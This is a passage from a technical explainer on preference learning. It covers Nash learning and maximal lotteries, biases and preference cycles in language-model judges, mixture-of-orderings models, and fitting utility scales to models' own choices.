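where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that raters prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no rival beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In practice, the policy trains against responses from its own current or earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers usually also penalise both players for moving away from the base model, which makes the equilibrium unique.

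*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without this penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if ties count as half a win for each side. Recorded choices give the same result if indifferent raters choose at random.

The researchers also tested the idea by training copies of Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. In the first population, three fifths of people preferred blue to red and the rest preferred red. Standard training with a reward model and self-play training both produced policies that nearly always answered blue.

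The researchers then added green as a third colour. The blue supporters ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the red supporters ranked them red, green, blue. These preferences follow the same pattern as the earlier 60–40 example and contain no cycle. The reward-trained policy switched almost entirely to red, which has the highest Borda score, while the self-play policy stayed with blue.

A third population did have a cycle with equal majorities. The self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, but the reward-trained policy always answered green. The true Borda scores were equal, so small random differences in sampling or training must have led it to green. These experiments confirm the theory for one prompt and three one-word answers. Open-ended text is much harder, because the policy has to find the equilibrium among too many responses to list.

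### The price of keeping cycles

Nash learning needs a preference model that stays accurate on new responses throughout training and compares responses with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Vector models reduce the computation needed for these comparisons, but finding the equilibrium still takes repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for their training method, the average of the policies from $T$ rounds is within an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of equilibrium. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many rounds.

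The problem can be tractable even for long tasks. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, for a class of decision problems with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy under pairwise preferences takes polynomial time to compute, as it does with ordinary rewards. The policy need not depend on earlier steps, but it may have to choose actions at random, whereas with ordinary rewards there is always an optimal policy that doesn't.

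Randomising is harmless when a user asks for a poem, but less acceptable when someone asks for medical advice twice and gets conflicting answers. A lottery doesn't satisfy everyone in a cycle either. In the example with equal groups, whichever response it draws, two thirds of raters would have preferred the same alternative.

When there is no cycle, an unpenalised lottery always follows the majority, even a majority of only 51%. In the colour simulation it therefore chose blue, although the Borda score favours red, the compromise. Nash learning also keeps the guarantee on lost average utility described earlier, but that guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't make blue the better answer here.

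If preferences are nearly transitive, representing cycles will improve these methods little. A developer could first check for cycles on a sample of subjective prompts by collecting a few hundred judgements on three responses to each. If most prompts show no cycle, a single score per response will reproduce the majority preferences, provided the scores are fitted to those majorities rather than to Borda scores.

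## Language models as raters

To get a preference label from a language model, a developer gives it a prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, asks which response is better, and records the letter it returns. People usually call a model in this role a judge. GPT-4 produced the rankings in Nectar and the ratings in UltraFeedback from similar instructions. If the developer can see the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B", one call yields a graded preference, such as 80% for A.

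A developer can also ask a language model the same question a hundred times, which few human raters would tolerate, to separate random variation in its answers from a consistent preference. But those answers are much less informative than one answer from each of a hundred people, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model judge changes its verdict on a pair of answers when their order is swapped. They used 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compared every pair of answers to the same question in both orders. Over ten runs of the test with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of inconsistent pairs had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. In a separate sample, the same judge was inconsistent on 44% of pairs. If each pair independently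 had that chance of being inconsistent on each run, the errors would partly average out over the 9,750 pairs, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.5 points. Most of the inconsistency must therefore recur on the same pairs.

### Position bias

The best-documented systematic error is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position, regardless of its quality. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave inconsistent judgements on 76% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

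A choice model can include position bias as a bonus $b$ for the response in the first slot:

$$P(i \succ j \mid i \text{ first}) = \sigma(u_i - u_j + b), \qquad P(i \succ j \mid i \text{ second}) = \sigma(u_i - u_j - b).$$

*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position term for each judge from pairs of summaries shown in both orders. The term was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so all three favoured the second slot. If these values are read as log-odds, the first of two equally good summaries would win 47%, 36% and 9% of the time, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders in 795 cases, and chose the second slot in 794 of them.

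The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two outputs in both orders, but developers combine the two answers in different ways. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B 70% of the time without position bias, and $b = -2.35$.

| Use of the answers | Share for A | Implied score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A always first, no swap | 18% | −1.50 |
| Average the two probabilities | 57% | 0.29 |
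| Average the two log-odds, or fit $b$ | 70% | 0.85 |
| Keep only pairs where both verdicts agree | 84% | 1.69 |

All three remedies give an even split when the responses are equally good, which removes the tilt towards one slot, but they give different estimates of the size of the preference. Averaging probabilities shrinks the gap between the responses' scores, more so when the bias is stronger. Keeping only agreements doubles the gap if the two verdicts are independent, because A then has to win twice. A developer who needs only the order of the responses can use any of the three. If the scores will be used to train a policy, averaging the log-odds is the better choice.

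Not every judging task has a large position bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges made 15,000 rankings of five responses each. The response in each slot was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where 20% would mean no bias. Scoring responses one at a time avoids the effect of response order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that these scores depend on the order of the score options and of the criteria in the instruction.

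### Biases that survive a swap

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's bias towards some feature of the text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own writing, and more generally text they find predictable. Length is another such feature. In the tests in *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice between two long answers 419 times, and it picked the longer answer in 248 of those cases.

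Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested such preferences in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of responses from the MT-Bench benchmark, rewrote the one a judge had rejected, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewrites made the response more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep its factual content unchanged. Across four judges, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, the preference flipped about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, even though each judge saw the pair in both orders. It flipped 9% of the time when the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7.

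The apparent robustness of separate scores doesn't seem to come only from a coarse scale missing small differences. In another test, the larger judges, when scoring responses separately, usually rated a response that followed the formatting instructions above one that broke them. Making the worse response assertive hardly changed this, but it made direct comparisons much less accurate. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, while their separate scores were equal 85% to 93% of the time.

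A biased judge can still be consistent. A judge that always prefers the longer response has transitive preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model can describe them with scores that measure length. Passing a consistency test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

### How often judges' preferences form cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Each judge compares three AI systems' responses to the same prompt in pairs, twice in each order, and the study averages the resulting probabilities. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. With ties allowed, a violation of transitivity can be a full cycle or a milder inconsistency, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C. The table gives the share of prompts with a violation, first with ties allowed and then with a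 winner assigned to every comparison.

| Gaps in quality, first to second and second to third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide, wide | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Wide, narrow | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Narrow, wide | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Narrow, narrow | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the violations involve ties, and full cycles are rare. GPT-3.5-Turbo has few cycles even though it is by far the worse judge. Swapping the order of the outputs reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders brings most of its preferences close to 50%, and the study suggests that other fixed biases then determine whether they fall above or below 50%.

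Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before answering made its verdicts more stable under a swap, but raised the number of prompts with violations in the hardest trio from 68 to 153.

AlpacaEval ranks systems by their win rate against one fixed baseline system. The study repeated the ranking with each of 20 systems as the baseline, and only 20% of the systems kept the same rank throughout. On average, two baselines gave the same rank to 61% of the systems. The rankings varied even though there were no majority cycles among the systems once the study averaged over both presentation orders. Some of the changes must come from near-equal systems swapping places by chance, but a ranking that depends on the baseline is a poor basis for comparing closely matched systems.

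A round robin, in which every system is compared with every other, does better. With Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the results and a correction for length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 systems, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. A full round robin of 20 systems needs 190 match-ups, but the study also describes a shorter tournament that did almost as well. It places each new system with about $\log_2 M$ match-ups, where $M$ is the number of systems.

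Rates from other studies are hard to compare with these because the studies count different things. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, the violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero and took the majority of three calls, so sampling noise can't explain much of this. Position bias could, because if a judge sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A and always picks the first answer, every trio forms a cycle.

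Tripathi and colleagues varied the order of the responses to limit this problem. On UltraFeedback, they found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. How each judge ranked two responses also depended on the other responses in the set, as in the earlier test with related models' answers. Replacing the last of three responses reversed the order of the other two in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger.

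*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Qwen2.5-Max, 68% of responses belong to a group linked by a chain of preferences that leads back to its start. A tie counts as a link in both directions. One contradictory link can add a whole group of responses to the total.

None of these judges is a current model. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the newest judges Feng and colleagues tested, were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all six answers. Human raters did no better on complex tasks, giving inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs.

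### Several orderings in one model

Most work on language model judges treats preference cycles as noise around one true ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) proposes that a single model can hold several orderings, each internally consistent, and answer from a different one each time.

One study tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers. In one, the model chooses the US city with more people, and in the other, the isotope with the longer half-life. In the remaining two, the model chooses the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should hit, with characters from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in a task, in both orders and with four wordings of the instruction. Random letters labelled the options.

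The first step was to test whether any single ordering could explain the answers. The researchers sorted the items by Borda score and measured how far, on average, the trios $T$ in that order fall short of strong stochastic transitivity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k) \in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big).$$

Sampling noise makes $D$ positive even when there is only one ordering. To estimate how large noise alone would make it, they fitted the best non-decreasing curve from gaps in Borda scores to preferences, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed $D$ was significantly larger than in the simulations in nearly all cases. The difference stayed significant when they kept the wording and the order fixed, so neither fully explains it.

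The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest values are somewhat doubtful, because a gap in Borda scores only approximates a gap in utility, and the approximation is worst when utilities are widely spread. This error seems unlikely to produce an excess of 9 points.

Next, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, like the mixtures for groups of human raters. For every question, the model draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

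$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}),$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering. The term $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin toss. The researchers included it because models often refuse to choose between two people's lives, or say they are picking at random.

The mixture can include up to five orderings. The researchers summarise how many a model uses with an effective number, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, which is 2 for two equally common orderings and 1.4 for a 90–10 split. An asterisk marks fits that failed the paper's convergence checks.

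| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
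| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The highest values are among the least certain. On simulated data, the method recovered one, two or three orderings well but was less accurate with five, and values of 4.89 and 4.86 are nearly at the limit. For jokes, the lowest and highest values above 1 both come from fits that didn't converge.

On the factual tasks, an extra ordering is a persistent mistake and can hardly reflect a value judgment. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 41st in its most common ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%.

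To check that the extra orderings weren't overfitting, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The researchers attribute the small gains to the models having close to one ordering for jokes and cities. The table doesn't support this, since OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 orderings on cities and five of the seven models have more than one on jokes. In those cases the extra orderings may describe the data without improving the predictions.

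The human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favours children and pregnant women and resembles the single ordering of Gemma 4 31B (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favours doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma's. Gemma 4 31B therefore agrees only with the majority, and none of its answers reflect the second ordering, though Chawla and colleagues count the match as a success for alignment. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, has two orderings, and neither resembles either of the two main human ones.

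### Other ways to get the same data

Chawla and colleagues describe models *as if* they held several orderings, but make no claim about the mechanism. They name two rival explanations. A model might weigh different attributes in different comparisons, like the rater who chose between accuracy, clarity and brevity. Or its noise might be correlated across items, which they concede their method can't distinguish from several orderings.

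Any single ordering of three outputs A, B and C satisfies at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the probabilities of the three statements add up to more than 2, no mix of orderings can produce them.

| Explanation | Can break strong transitivity | Can produce majority cycles | Highest total around a trio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One scale, equal independent noise | No | No | 2 |
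| One scale, unequal or correlated normal noise | Yes | No | 2 |
| Several orderings | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Deciding attribute depends on the pair | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The paper's main example is a majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Neither of the first two explanations can account for this cycle. If a model gave each of the three answers 80% of the time, a mixture of orderings couldn't account for it either, because the three probabilities would sum to 2.4 and a mixture allows at most 2. A cycle at temperature zero doesn't rule out a mixture, because the model then gives only its most probable answer, and a mixture's most probable answers can also form a cycle.

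There is some evidence that the attributes judges consider depend on the pair they are comparing, which Feng and colleagues call *situational preference*. They had judges write their own list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. Inconsistency between the two presentation orders fell by 16%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11%. If shifting criteria were the main cause, one would expect larger drops, although the judges may not have followed their lists closely.

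The mixture results show at most that several orderings explain part of the inconsistency in some models. OLMo 3 7B has one of the largest shortfalls on half-lives, 7.7 points, yet its effective number of orderings is 1.00. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found essentially one ordering, but the tests with fixed wording and order still detected violations in all eight. Something other than a mixture must cause those violations.

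### Training a reward model on a judge's labels

An ordinary reward model can't represent a cycle in a judge's preferences, so it averages the judge's contradictions into one set of scores. Those scores depend on which responses were sampled and how often each pair was compared. If the judge holds several orderings, the scores are a compromise between them, as they are when human raters disagree.

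A systematic bias does more damage, because the reward model can learn it as though it were quality. Even a mild one matters. In the five-response rankings mentioned above, the longer of two responses ranked higher 53.7% of the time. Suppose this preference is pure bias and the reward model learns it as a fixed bonus of 0.15. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of giving the longer of two equally good responses are then 4.4 times the base model's. More labels from the same judge would make the estimate of the bonus more precise but would not remove it.

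Leaderboards have the same weakness. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked systems in MT-Bench more assertive, and the systems rose sharply in a ranking based on direct comparisons. A ranking based on separate scores changed much less.

Models trained to act as judges can also inherit cycles. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, and on their measure 64% of responses were in contradictory groups, close to the teacher's 68%. Removing the verdicts that caused the contradictions, about a fifth of the data, cut the trained model's figure to 50%, whereas removing a random fifth made little difference. Agreement with human raters improved much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

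Using several different judges should help more than asking one judge repeatedly, provided they don't share biases. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. A sample of human labels is still necessary to find the biases the judges share.

### Putting a model's own preferences on one scale

Some researchers fit choice models to a language model's answers to learn what the model itself prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They pooled the answers from both orders of each pair and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean and variance. Each response also has its own mean and variance in the version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model that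 uses normal distributions.

Larger models' choices fitted the scale better, and the probability of a preference cycle among three outcomes was below 1% for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Chawla and colleagues present their results as evidence against this kind of single scale, but the two papers conflict less than it seems. Their test rejects models in which every item has the same noise. If each item has its own variance, strong transitivity can fail even on a single scale. For example, if X, Y and Z have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the model predicts 92% for X over Y, 57% for Y over Z, and only 69% for X over Z. Majority cycles would contradict the scale, but Mazeika and colleagues found few in the largest models. The seven open models in the later study are mostly small, with between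 7 and 35 billion parameters.

A good fit doesn't show that a model has only one ordering. If a model answers from the order A, B, C 60% of the time and from B, C, A otherwise, its majority preferences are transitive, and a single scale predicts the direction of all of them correctly. Later studies that use this accuracy as a check therefore can't rule out such a mixture from it alone. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to one model ten times each and used the accuracy of the fitted scale as its measure of coherence. Predicting the percentages for held-out pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did, is a stricter test. Pooling answers across the two presentation orders also hides position effects, since a model that always picks the first option listed for a pair will look indifferent between the two outcomes.

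Even an accurate scale may predict little about what a model will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 such scales, each with more than 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. The researchers then gave the models competitive tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Some outcomes were high on the model's own scale and others low, and judges compared the resulting work in both orders. The study reports that the models' stated preferences failed to act as incentives.
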